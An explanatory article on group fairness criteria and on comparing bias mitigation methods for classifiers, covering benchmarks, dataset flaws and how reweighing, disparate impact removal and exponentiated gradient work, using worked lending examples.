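# Comparing bias mitigation methods, and how far fairness toolkits support regression

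## Group fairness and the three stages at which bias can be mitigated

In machine learning, bias mitigation means changing a predictive model, its data or the use of its outputs so that predictions differ less between groups of people, such as men and women. Lenders, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail, and a model that is accurate on average can still systematically disadvantage one group. Research on the subject is fairly young. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) found fewer than ten publications a year on mitigation methods from 2009 to 2016, 46 in 2018, and 341 in total by their last search in July 2022.

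Group fairness is any requirement that some statistic of a model's predictions or errors be similar across groups. The main alternative, individual fairness, is the principle that similar people should get similar predictions. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that individual fairness often fails because "similar" is hard to define. Group fairness doesn't need such a definition, since its statistics can be computed by counting.

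### One lender, two kinds of prediction

A lender might have records of past borrowers that show their income, debts, job and years of credit history, and whether each repaid. Supervised learning fits a rule to examples like these, whose outcomes the lender already knows, to predict the outcome for a new applicant. The task is classification if the prediction is a category, such as approve or refuse, and regression if it is a number, such as a loan amount of $4,000 or $11,500.

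Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, point out that a classifier is often built from a regression. The learning algorithm estimates a score, such as the probability p that an applicant will repay, and the lender approves everyone above some threshold. If a good loan earns G and a bad one loses L, approving an applicant is profitable on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, that is, when p is greater than L/(L + G). This threshold is 50% when L equals G, and higher when L is greater than G. Predicting a loan amount requires no threshold, because the predicted number is itself the decision.

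### The criteria, computed on twenty applicants

The sensitive attribute is the characteristic, such as sex or race, whose groups the lender compares. Suppose that a model has decided on ten applicants from each of two groups, and that the lender somehow knows what all twenty would have done with the money. (In practice nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.)

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
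|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Would repay | 8 | 5 |
| Would repay, and approved | 6 | 2 |
| Would default | 2 | 5 |
| Would default, and approved | 1 | 1 |
| **Selection rate** | 7/10 = 70% | 3/10 = 30% |
| **True positive rate** | 6/8 = 75% | 2/5 = 40% |
| **False positive rate** | 1/2 = 50% | 1/5 = 20% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model approves. The true positive rate is the share approved among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share approved among people who would default.

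Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute. For a yes-or-no decision Ŷ and a group A, this means equal selection rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2). The selection rates of the model in the table differ by 40 percentage points.

Equalized odds requires the decision to be independent of the group among people with the same true outcome Y, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 2) for both y = 1 (repays) and y = 0 (defaults). The groups therefore need equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and here the gaps are 35 and 30 points. The general name for this condition is separation, and it also makes sense when Y is a number. A weaker version, called equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

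Neither demographic parity nor equalized odds implies the other. If the lender also approves the four remaining defaulters in group 2 and changes nothing else, both selection rates become 70%. Demographic parity then holds, but three of the five people in group 2 who would have repaid still don't get a loan. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equalized odds, criticizes demographic parity because a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. A lender that never errs would approve all eight good payers in group 1, all five in group 2, and no defaulters. Equalized odds would hold, with true positive rates of 100% and false positive rates of zero in both groups, but the selection rates would be 80% and 50%.

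The word "positive" can mislead readers of published results. Barocas and colleagues warn that in default prediction the positive class is commonly the bad outcome, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) uses two lending datasets of this kind, in which a high "selection rate" means that the model predicts default for many people in the group.

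### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Deleting the sensitive attribute, an approach called fairness through unawareness, can fail to remove bias because other features carry the same information. These features are called proxies. For lending, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations.

Many weak proxies together can predict someone's group accurately. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. One visit tells you almost nothing, but a browsing history contains many such signals. Suppose that two groups are equal in size and that a feature is normally distributed in each, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Guessing someone's group from that feature alone works 54% of the time. With a hundred independent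 features like it, the figure is 84%, and with four hundred it is 98%. An algorithm that would have used the deleted column can then make essentially the same predictions from the others.

Hardt and colleagues tested a race-blind rule, which sets one threshold for everybody, on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Among people who did not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people.

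The lender could also delete the proxies, but a proxy usually carries some legitimate information about repayment, so deleting it makes predictions worse. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, gives the example of length of credit history, which can stand in for age but is also useful to an underwriter. Proxies are also hard to find. A yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for only a handful of people in a group and "no" for everyone outside it may have a tiny overall correlation with the group, yet it identifies those few people as members with certainty. Sharma proposes adjusting proxies instead of dropping them.

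*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports a counterexample, in which unawareness (deleting the group column) outperformed explicit fairness interventions. But the loan data were synthetic, and according to the paper, real data may contain stronger proxies. Deletion should work when proxies are weak, so the result is weak evidence that it would work for a lender with real data. Regardless of how deletion affects the predictions, a lender without the group column cannot compute the table above, so it cannot find out whether it has a fairness problem.

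### What each family changes, and the access it needs

Bias mitigation methods fall into three families, which *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) separates by whether the user may modify the training data, may modify the learning procedure, or can only treat the finished model as a black box.

Pre-processing changes or reweights the training data before training. For example, the lender might give extra weight to repaid loans from group 2. This approach is attractive because the lender can then use whatever algorithm it already has. Ferrara worries that editing the data can destroy legitimate predictive patterns, and that these methods often lack strong guarantees about how much accuracy the final model will lose.

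In-processing changes the training objective or procedure, so it requires control of the training code. The algorithm might, for example, search for the model with the fewest mistakes among those whose selection rates for different groups lie within, say, five percentage points of each other. Ferrara expects this family to reach the best trade-offs because the algorithm weighs accuracy and fairness together, and gives dependence on particular model architectures as its main drawback. Not all in-processing methods have this drawback. A reduction turns training under a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary weighted training problems, and can use almost any learning algorithm to solve them.

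Post-processing changes a model's outputs without changing the model, typically by setting a different approval threshold for each group. It is sometimes the only option because, as Narla points out, a vendor may retrain the model on its own schedule, or the lender may see only the predictions returned by an outside service. But setting thresholds for equalized odds by the method of Hardt and colleagues requires more than the model's outputs. The lender needs the score, group and true outcome of past cases, and it needs the group of every new applicant to apply the thresholds. This is a serious obstacle in US lending because, in Sharma's summary, anti-discrimination law treats deciding by race or sex as disparate treatment.

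Most of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues collected used in-processing (212), while 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing. Seventy of the publications combined or compared more than one type. These counts don't measure how well each type works.

Two open-source Python libraries implement methods from this literature. IBM Research released AIF360 (AI Fairness 360) in 2018 with nine mitigation algorithms covering all three families. Bellamy and colleagues designed it so that users call every algorithm in the same way, which makes comparisons convenient. Fairlearn grew out of a project at Microsoft Research in New York, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. It combines tools for measuring gaps between groups with mitigation algorithms that work on any learner with standard functions for fitting a model and predicting.

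The libraries can give different numbers for metrics that sound alike. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* defines the equalized odds difference as the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, which is 35 points for the twenty applicants. AIF360's average odds difference is the mean of the two gaps, which is 32.5 points. Fairlearn's guide also calls equalized odds stricter than demographic parity, which is not true in general, because the lender that never errs satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity.

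### What a constraint costs in accuracy

A fairness constraint can never raise the best achievable accuracy, because it only rules models out. Whether it lowers that accuracy, and by how much, depends on the criterion. In the earlier example, the lender that never errs approves eight applicants in group 1 and five in group 2. Demographic parity requires it to approve the same number, k, in both groups. It then makes at least |8 − k| + |k − 5| mistakes, which is at least 3 for any k, so no model can exceed an accuracy of 17 out of 20, or 85%. Equalized odds doesn't lower this lender's accuracy, because a lender that never errs already satisfies it.

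Real scores are imperfect, and then equalized odds costs something too. Hardt and colleagues worked out the price on their credit scores, for a lender that breaks even when an applicant has an 82% chance of not defaulting:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|
| One race-blind threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

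Equalized odds reduces profit much more than equal opportunity does because the scores predict default better for white people than for the other groups, and the lender must classify everybody as poorly as the group it predicts worst. This is a form of levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) claims more broadly that criteria based on error rates can often be met with little or no loss, and it cites Hardt and colleagues in support. But in their lending example, equalized odds gives up a fifth of the profit, which is a substantial loss. The paper also cites Rodolfa and colleagues, who provide better support because they evened out true positive rates after training on several public-policy tasks with virtually no loss of precision.

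All of this assumes the best model a lender could have, which few lenders do. The model in the table is right about 13 of 20 applicants, or 65%. A model with better information might approve six good payers in group 1, and five good payers and one defaulter in group 2. It would satisfy demographic parity and be right about 17 applicants. Even without better information, lenders can often choose between models, since Fairlearn's maintainers observe that many models of similar accuracy can differ dramatically in how they affect subgroups.

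The benefit a lender gets from a fairness constraint also depends on the starting model. Narla applied a single post-processing method in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education. It reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 pairs of model and dataset whose selection rates had differed between groups by more than 20 points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 pairs where the difference had been less than 5 points. In each of the other five of the 14 pairs, the failure reverses under one of two checks, setting a minimum group size or fitting thresholds on held-out data. A lender whose model is already close to parity may still end up with a wider gap.

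The largest body of evidence that accuracy and fairness can rise together comes from a regression task, property tax assessment. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used data on 26 million sales in 95% of US counties. Assessors estimate what each house would sell for, mostly from sparse data, and their estimates drift towards the local average. They overvalue cheap houses and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap houses pay more than their share of the tax. In simulated assessments, extra information about the property usually improved accuracy, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Existing assessments had a lot of room to improve, since only 16% of assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used regression-based models. Smith and colleagues improved the inputs and imposed no fairness constraint, so their result supports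 improving the data before applying mitigation. It does not show what happens once a model is as accurate as the data allow.

They also had to measure fairness differently, with statistics from tax economics that compare cheap houses with expensive ones, because predicted prices and loan amounts have no selection rate or false positives. Anyone choosing a mitigation method for approve-or-refuse decisions therefore needs to know which of the three families loses the least accuracy for a given reduction in the gap between groups. If the output is a number, they need to know which methods exist and which of them a lender can run with AIF360, Fairlearn or another library.

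## Choosing the data, the labels and the fairness criterion

Which family loses the least accuracy depends partly on choices that researchers make before they run any method. The choice of datasets alone can change which family looks better. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, ran seven mitigation methods on 44 datasets and checked which methods ever produced the smallest gap between groups. On the three most popular datasets in the field, a pre-processing method called Learning Fair Representations sometimes did, while the only post-processing method never did. On five datasets from another benchmark, the post-processing method sometimes did and Learning Fair Representations never did. This comparison ignores accuracy, so it doesn't show which method has the best trade-off, but two researchers with different datasets could easily have formed opposite impressions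 of the two families.

The number of groups, the form of the output, the fairness criterion and the labels can all have similar effects.

### The design of ABCFair

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) is a benchmark that treats these choices as settings to vary. Its software loads the data and supplies the sensitive attribute in several formats, applies a mitigation method before, during or after the training of a neural network, and scores the results under seven fairness criteria. Defrance and colleagues ran each method at a range of strengths with five random seeds, then reported the best performance each method reached within a set limit on unfairness.

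They compared ten methods:

- **Pre-processing (four):** Data Repairer and Learning Fair Representations try to remove the correlation between the features and the sensitive attribute. Label Flipping changes some of the labels, and Prevalence Sampling over- or undersamples certain groups.
- **In-processing (five):** Prejudice Remover and two "fairret" methods add a penalty for unfairness to the training objective. LAFTR penalizes the network when a second network can guess the sensitive attribute from its internal representation. Exponentiated Gradient is a reduction.
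- **Post-processing (one):** Error Parity sets a separate threshold for each group.

Defrance and colleagues list seven earlier benchmarks: those by Cardoso and colleagues (2019), Friedler and colleagues (2019), Biswas and Rajan (2020) and Islam and colleagues (2021), along with Fairea (2021), *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) and *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023).

| Benchmark | Pre | In | Post | Criteria | Several sensitive attributes | Biased and less biased labels |
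|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardoso and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | no | yes (synthetic data) |
| Friedler and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | yes | no |
| Biswas and Rajan | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | yes | no |
| Fairea | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | no | no |
| Islam and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | yes | no |
| Han and colleagues | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | no | no |
| *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | yes | no |
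| Defrance and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 1 | 7 | yes | yes |

Only three of the seven earlier benchmarks include all three families of methods, so the other four cannot be used to rank them. ABCFair can, but its results for post-processing come from a single method.

### Two groups or many

The simplest format for a sensitive attribute is binary, with one advantaged and one disadvantaged group. A parallel format covers several attributes but checks them one at a time, while an intersectional format treats every combination, such as Black women, as its own group. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white men and Black women, and 30% of white women and Black men, and the four groups are equal in size. The approval rate is then 50% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, so the parallel format misses the gap of 40 percentage points that the intersectional format shows.

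Defrance and colleagues define the violation of a criterion as the largest relative deviation of any group's rate from the overall rate. If two groups have selection rates of 70% and 30% and the overall rate is 50%, the violation is 0.4. They report in most detail on ACSPublicCoverage, which uses US census data to predict whether a person on a low income has public health insurance. On this task, without mitigation, the same kind of network had a demographic parity violation of 0.046 in the binary format, 0.17 in the parallel format and 0.48 in the intersectional format, measured on its predicted probabilities.

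Finer formats also favour methods that can handle them. Only two of the ten methods, the in-processing fairret penalties, can target several attributes in parallel. Learning Fair Representations can target only two groups. The pre-processing methods had trouble meeting the strictest limits even in the binary format.

Researchers often choose labels and sensitive attributes for convenience. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) restricts its comparison to binary labels and binary sensitive attributes, which AIF360 supports natively for all of its mitigation methods. This restriction makes the comparison consistent, but the results cannot show how the methods would perform with four racial groups.

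### Probabilities or decisions

A lender might want its model to give a yes or no, or a probability that a loan officer can weigh against other information. Demographic parity can hold for one of these outputs and fail for the other. Suppose six of ten applicants in group 1 score 0.6 and four score 0.35, while four of ten in group 2 score 0.8 and six score 0.3. The average score is 0.5 in both groups, which satisfies mean demographic parity, the weaker requirement that the average prediction be the same in every group. But if the lender approves everyone who scores above 0.5, it approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2.

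In ABCFair, the ranking of the methods reverses depending on whether they are compared on probabilities or on yes-or-no decisions. For probabilities, Defrance and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. One of the fairret penalties met every limit on demographic parity violation and kept the unmitigated network's AUROC of 81.2%, while Error Parity's AUROC fell to between 68% and 70%. For yes-or-no decisions they measured accuracy, which was 78.8% without mitigation. With several attributes in parallel and a violation of at most 0.10, Error Parity still reached 77.5%. The fairret penalties never met that limit, and the only other method that did was Exponentiated Gradient, with an accuracy of 49.6%.

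Neither result is strong evidence against the losing family of methods. A yes-or-no output doesn't rank the people it approves, so its AUROC is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of negative cases that the model gets right). AUROC therefore puts a method built for decisions at a large disadvantage. The 49.6% accuracy is much worse than the roughly 70% that a model would get on this task by giving everybody the same answer. The reduction seems to have failed on this particular neural network, which is little evidence about reductions in general.

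### The criterion and access to the sensitive attribute

A method usually does best on the criterion it was designed for. None of the four pre-processing methods in ABCFair can directly target equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, whereas Exponentiated Gradient, Error Parity and both fairret penalties can. Switching a comparison from demographic parity to equal opportunity therefore puts pre-processing at a disadvantage, and in ABCFair the pre-processing methods did meet fewer of the stricter limits after the switch. However, LAFTR and Prejudice Remover still reached good trade-offs on equal opportunity, even though they cannot target it either.

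Researchers also choose which steps can use the sensitive attribute. If they withhold it from the model but give it to the post-processing step, post-processing has more information than the other methods. If no method can use it at prediction time, the comparison has to exclude group-specific thresholds. ABCFair lets users choose whether the model itself has access to the attribute. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) leaves the group variable out of the features in all of its experiments.

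### Biased labels

Comparisons normally measure accuracy against the labels in the dataset. If those labels came from prejudiced decisions, repeating the prejudice raises a model's measured accuracy. Suppose that six of ten girls and six of ten boys would pass an exam, but teachers predict a pass for those six girls and only four of those six boys. A model that copies the teachers is 100% accurate against their labels but 90% accurate against the exam results, because it is wrong about two of the twenty pupils. A model that predicts a pass for exactly the twelve pupils who would pass satisfies demographic parity and is 100% accurate against the results, but only 90% accurate against the teachers' labels.

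Testing this with real people requires a dataset with both kinds of label. Lenders and Calders (2022) created one in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, using data on 856 high-school students whose results were known. Participants read descriptions of the students and guessed their results, and the guesses were biased against men. Defrance and colleagues trained every method on these human guesses. They found the usual trade-off, with accuracy falling as fairness rose, when they scored the models against more guesses of the same kind, but accuracy and fairness rose together when they used the real results instead. The methods with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the real results.

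So the trade-off comes partly from scoring against biased labels, which can also affect the ranking of methods. It is hard to tell how large the effect is from one small dataset, whose bias came from participants in an experiment and whose "fair" labels may still be somewhat biased. The effect also depends on whether the constraint corrects the particular bias in the labels. If true outcomes differ between groups, demographic parity reduces accuracy even with perfect labels, as it did for the lender that never errs.

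Han and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond by reporting several performance measures besides accuracy. I do not expect this to help much, because all of those measures use the same labels.

Because such datasets are scarce, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) instead start from real data with little discrimination and add controlled amounts of label bias and selection bias. They keep the fair version for scoring.

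### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Most comparisons use neither kind of dataset. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS and 35 of German Credit, all of which have serious faults.

Adult contains data on 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that this cutoff distorts results. In 1994 it was at the 76th percentile of all incomes, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicts an income of $50,000 or less for every woman is therefore right for about 89% of them. An ordinary logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, whereas models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

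Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with the exact incomes, moved the cutoff between roughly $6,000 and $70,000, and applied one mitigation method from each family. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more at a cutoff near $25,000 than at one near $50,000. A researcher who uses only the standard $50,000 cutoff will probably underestimate how much enforcing fairness reduces accuracy at other cutoffs.

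COMPAS is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The dataset of the same name comes from the news organization ProPublica, which collected records from Broward County, Florida, to audit the tool. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a mistake in the dataset's two-year file. ProPublica dropped people whom it had observed for less than two years, but only if they had not reoffended. This left 998 extra reoffenders in a file of 7,214 people and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates of the original tool, but new models trained on the file learn the inflated rate.

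Even in a corrected COMPAS file, the labels record arrests rather than crimes. Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that arrests depend on where and how the police work, so the error in the label is correlated with race. If a method equalizes true positive rates among people whom the police arrested again, the rates may still differ among people who committed another crime.

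Some of the unfairness in published results on COMPAS may also be noise. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models had radically different error rates for the same groups. Combining the predictions of many models shrank the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8% and 3%. When a mitigation method appears to close a large gap in one trained model, much of that gap may have been noise.

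German Credit has only 1,000 rows, from loans a bank made between 1973 and 1975. It leaves out everyone the bank refused and deliberately overrepresents bad loans. The worst problem for fairness research is that nobody can recover the borrowers' sex, because one code covers single men as well as women who were married, divorced or separated. The original documentation wrongly assigned each code to a single sex, and a correction came out in 2019. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) still treats sex as the dataset's protected attribute, and *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) still sorts the borrowers into men and women.

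### What the census-based datasets repair

Ding and colleagues released a replacement called folktables, a Python package that builds prediction tasks from the American Community Survey. Its five standard tasks are predicting income, public health insurance, employment, commuting time and whether someone has moved house. The national versions for 2018 contain between 620,937 and 3,236,107 people. Folktables fixes the small samples, outdated records and poor documentation. Its sample is also more representative than most because the law requires people to answer the survey. Users can also change the income cutoff.

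The package also provides each task for every state and for each year from 2014 to 2018, which reveals variation that a single dataset would miss. On the income task, Ding and colleagues found that enforcing demographic parity with group-specific thresholds reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others. A model that satisfied demographic parity in the state where it was trained often violated it in other states. Results varied much less over time, and models that satisfied the criterion in 2014 still did so in 2018.

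Folktables covers only the United States, and one of its tasks is to predict whether someone commutes for more than 20 minutes, which few institutions need to do. Its labels are survey answers rather than decisions by a lender or a judge, so researchers cannot use it to test what mitigation does when labels reflect prejudice.

### Whether there is a gap to close

A large, clean dataset is a poor test if an ordinary model already treats the groups alike. Han and colleagues checked for this in the Fair Fairness Benchmark, which covers only in-processing, with binary labels and binary sensitive attributes. Earlier papers' accuracies on Adult differed by as much as 17 percentage points, so to remove differences in data preparation they scaled numerical features and encoded categories the same way for every dataset. They then trained ordinary models ten times on each dataset, with different splits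 and random seeds. The table gives the gap in selection rates, in percentage points, with its standard deviation.

| Dataset | Gap by sex | Gap by race or age | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 12.2 ± 0.7 (race) | yes |
| COMPAS | 13.4 ± 2.5 | 16.8 ± 3.5 (race) | yes |
| ACSIncome | 9.1 ± 0.3 | 9.8 ± 0.4 (race) | yes |
| ACSTravelTime | 8.6 ± 0.5 | 9.6 ± 0.7 (race) | yes |
| German Credit | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 12.2 ± 6.0 (age) | no |
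| Bank Marketing | not tested | 10.9 ± 4.3 (age) | no |
| KDDCensus | 3.6 ± 1.6 | 1.4 ± 1.2 (race) | no |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 2.1 ± 0.6 | 0.5 ± 0.3 (race) | no |
| ACSEmployment | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 1.4 ± 0.4 (race) | no |
| ACSMobility | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.1 ± 0.2 (race) | no |

A dataset is "suitable" here if it has a gap that is large enough to reduce and stable from one run to the next. German Credit and Bank Marketing fail because the gap varies too much between runs, and the other four fail because it is too small. This definition doesn't cover label quality, so Adult and COMPAS pass despite the problems with their labels.

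Whether a dataset is useful for comparing mitigation methods also depends on the fairness criterion. On ACSEmployment, the selection rates of men and women differ by only 0.6 points, but the violation of equalized odds is 10.8 points, so the dataset could still be useful for a comparison based on error rates.

ACSPublicCoverage, which fails here, is the task that Defrance and colleagues report in most detail. There was little unfairness to remove in the binary format, which helps to explain why so many of their methods seemed not to reduce performance there. However, the two benchmarks used different data under the same name. Han and colleagues had 138,554 rows and Defrance and colleagues had 1,138,289, and ordinary models were about 72% accurate in one and 79% in the other.

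Across 45,079 runs, Han and colleagues found that HSIC, a penalty based on the statistical dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute, gave the best overall trade-off, though it did less well on images. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second model that predicts the sensitive attribute, was unstable and hard to control. Fairness also fluctuated more than accuracy during training on tables and images, so comparing methods on one run each is risky.

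### What recent comparisons use

Three old datasets, Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, remain standard. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 48 uses of Adult, 37 of German Credit and 30 of COMPAS in the literature it covers. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) builds its 44 tasks from these three, Bank Marketing and a medical survey called MEPS, and includes German Credit with sex as the sensitive attribute. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* uses the AIF360 versions of the same three and Bank Marketing. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) keeps Adult and COMPAS but replaces German Credit with newer data on credit card defaults. It states that its datasets need no further cleaning, which Barenstein's findings contradict for COMPAS.

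Some comparisons use newer datasets, at least in part. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* already used all five folktables tasks, with four racial groups. *Where to Intervene?* combines Adult with ACSIncome and synthetic data whose bias the researchers control. Narla replaces Adult with folktables but keeps COMPAS.

Even with a good dataset, fairness results can mislead if researchers change the proportions of groups and outcomes in the test set. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined studies that had reported good results from language models as classifiers. Those studies used test sets with equal numbers from each group and each outcome. Li and colleagues found that this balancing improved measured fairness by 36% to 138% compared with realistic proportions.

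### Settings that every comparison should state

Documentation often leaves these settings out. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, propose a standard information sheet for mitigation methods. For 11 of the 13 AIF360 methods they checked, they could not find a clear statement of whether the method handles more than two groups. A comparison should give at least the following:

- the version, place, year and size of the dataset, the cleaning steps, and whether the test set keeps realistic proportions
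- what the label records, who or what produced it, and any cutoff that turns a number into a yes or no
- the sensitive attributes, the groups, and whether combinations count as groups
- which methods see the sensitive attribute in training, and which see it at prediction time
- whether the output is a decision or a probability
- the formula for the fairness criterion, and which methods can target it
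- the base model, with its accuracy and its gap before mitigation
- the number of splits and random seeds, and how much the results vary between them

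## How the methods in each family work on classifiers

How a method works determines which fairness criteria it can target and when it needs the sensitive attribute. To illustrate, suppose that a lender has records of 60 men, 40 of whom repaid their loans, and 40 women, 10 of whom repaid. The only feature is whether each person had a full-time job.

| | Men who repaid | Men who defaulted | Women who repaid | Women who defaulted |
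|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time job | 36 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| No full-time job | 4 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The most accurate model that uses this feature approves everyone with a full-time job. This "job rule" is wrong about 20 of the 100 people and approves 73% of the men and 35% of the women.

### Reweighing

Reweighing is a pre-processing method that changes how much each row counts in training. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give every row with group a and label y the weight

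w(a, y) = P(a)P(y) / P(a, y).

The numerator is the share of rows that would have this combination if the label were independent of the group, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. In the example, 60% of people are men and 50% of all people repaid, so if repayment were independent of sex, 30% of the rows would be men who repaid. The actual share is 40%, so these men get a weight of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

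| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid | 40 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |
| Men who defaulted | 20 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| Women who repaid | 10 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2 | 20 |
| Women who defaulted | 30 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.67 | 20 |

Weighting changes the positive rate from 67% for men and 25% for women to 50% for both (30/60 and 20/40). During training, a mistake about a woman who repaid now counts twice. If the learning algorithm can't use weights, the lender can draw a new sample with 30, 30, 20 and 20 people in the four cells. Reweighing has no tuning parameter, and it needs the sensitive attribute only for the training data.

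When reweighing fails, it usually leaves a gap between the groups. It makes the label independent of the group, but the features still carry information about both. In the weighted data, people with full-time jobs count as 43 who repaid and 16 who defaulted, while the others count as 7 who repaid and 34 who defaulted. The job rule is therefore still the most accurate model, and the gap is still 38 percentage points. Adding sex as a feature doesn't help, because in the weighted data most full-time workers of each sex repaid and most other people of each sex defaulted. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) found that reweighing often left substantial gaps on real data too.

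Kamiran and Calders also describe massaging, a more intrusive method that changes labels. It first trains an ordinary model to score everybody. It then relabels the highest-scoring women who defaulted as having repaid, and an equal number of the lowest-scoring men who repaid as having defaulted. The number of changes in each group is the gap in positive rates times the sizes of the two groups, divided by the total number of people, which is 0.417 × 60 × 40 / 100 = 10 here. Both positive rates are then 50%. Choosing borderline cases limits the damage to accuracy, but the lender is now training on 20 labels it knows are wrong. Massaging makes more sense when the original labels came from prejudiced decisions than when they record repayment.

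### The disparate impact remover

The disparate impact remover leaves the labels alone and edits the features, so that a feature's value no longer reveals the group. The method comes from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), and for a numeric feature x it computes

x′ = (1 − λ)x + λQ(Fₐ(x)).

Here Fₐ(x) is a person's rank within group a, expressed as the share of the group at or below x. Q(u) is the median of the groups' values at rank u, which for two groups is their average. The tuning parameter λ runs from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair).

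The paper illustrates this with made-up test scores that average 550 for women and 400 for men, with standard deviations of 100 and 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so full repair gives both of them 625. With λ = 0.5, the woman would get 687.5 and the man 562.5. Repair never changes the order of scores within each group.

The repair doesn't use labels, and the lender can train any model on the result. But it only works for features with an order, and the experiments in the paper dropped unordered categories. The lender must also transform the features of every new applicant, according to the documentation for MathWorks' *disparateImpactRemover*. This requires knowing the applicant's group, even if group isn't an input to the model. In AIF360, each repair handles a single sensitive attribute.

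Because the method repairs each feature separately, combinations of features can still reveal the group. Suppose that, after full repair, half of the men and half of the women have a high income, and half of each have high savings. If the men with high incomes are also the men with high savings, but no woman has both, a model that approves only people with both will approve half of the men and none of the women.

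The other common problem is that the repair removes useful information. The paper measures usefulness by averaging the accuracy on good and bad outcomes. Full repair reduced this score from about 74% to 72% on Adult, but from about 72% to 50% on German Credit, which is no better than random guessing. A lender should therefore try several values of λ before settling on full repair.

### The exponentiated gradient reduction

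Neither of these pre-processing methods checks what the trained model does. Agarwal and colleagues' exponentiated gradient reduction, an in-processing method, trains a model, measures the gap, changes the training problem and repeats. For demographic parity, it looks for the lowest-error classifier whose selection rate in every group is within ε of the overall rate.

Each group has two constraints, because its rate can be too high or too low. The method attaches a price λₖ ≥ 0 to each constraint and combines everything into one formula, the Lagrangian:

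L(h, λ) = error(h) + Σₖ λₖ(gₖ(h) − ε).

For a classifier h, gₖ(h) is how far a group's selection rate is above the overall rate (or below it, for the other constraint). The method treats this as a game between two players. The first chooses the classifier to minimize L, and the second chooses the multipliers, whose sum cannot exceed a limit B, to maximize it. When the classifier breaks a constraint, the second player can increase L by raising that constraint's multiplier, which increases the first player's penalty for breaking it.

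The algorithm plays the game in rounds:

1. It sets the prices using the violations so far. The price of a constraint grows exponentially with its running total of violations, which gives the method its name.
2. It converts the prices into weights on the training data and trains the base model.
3. It measures the new model's violations and adds them to the running totals.
4. It averages all the models and all the prices so far, and stops if neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by deviating from these averages.

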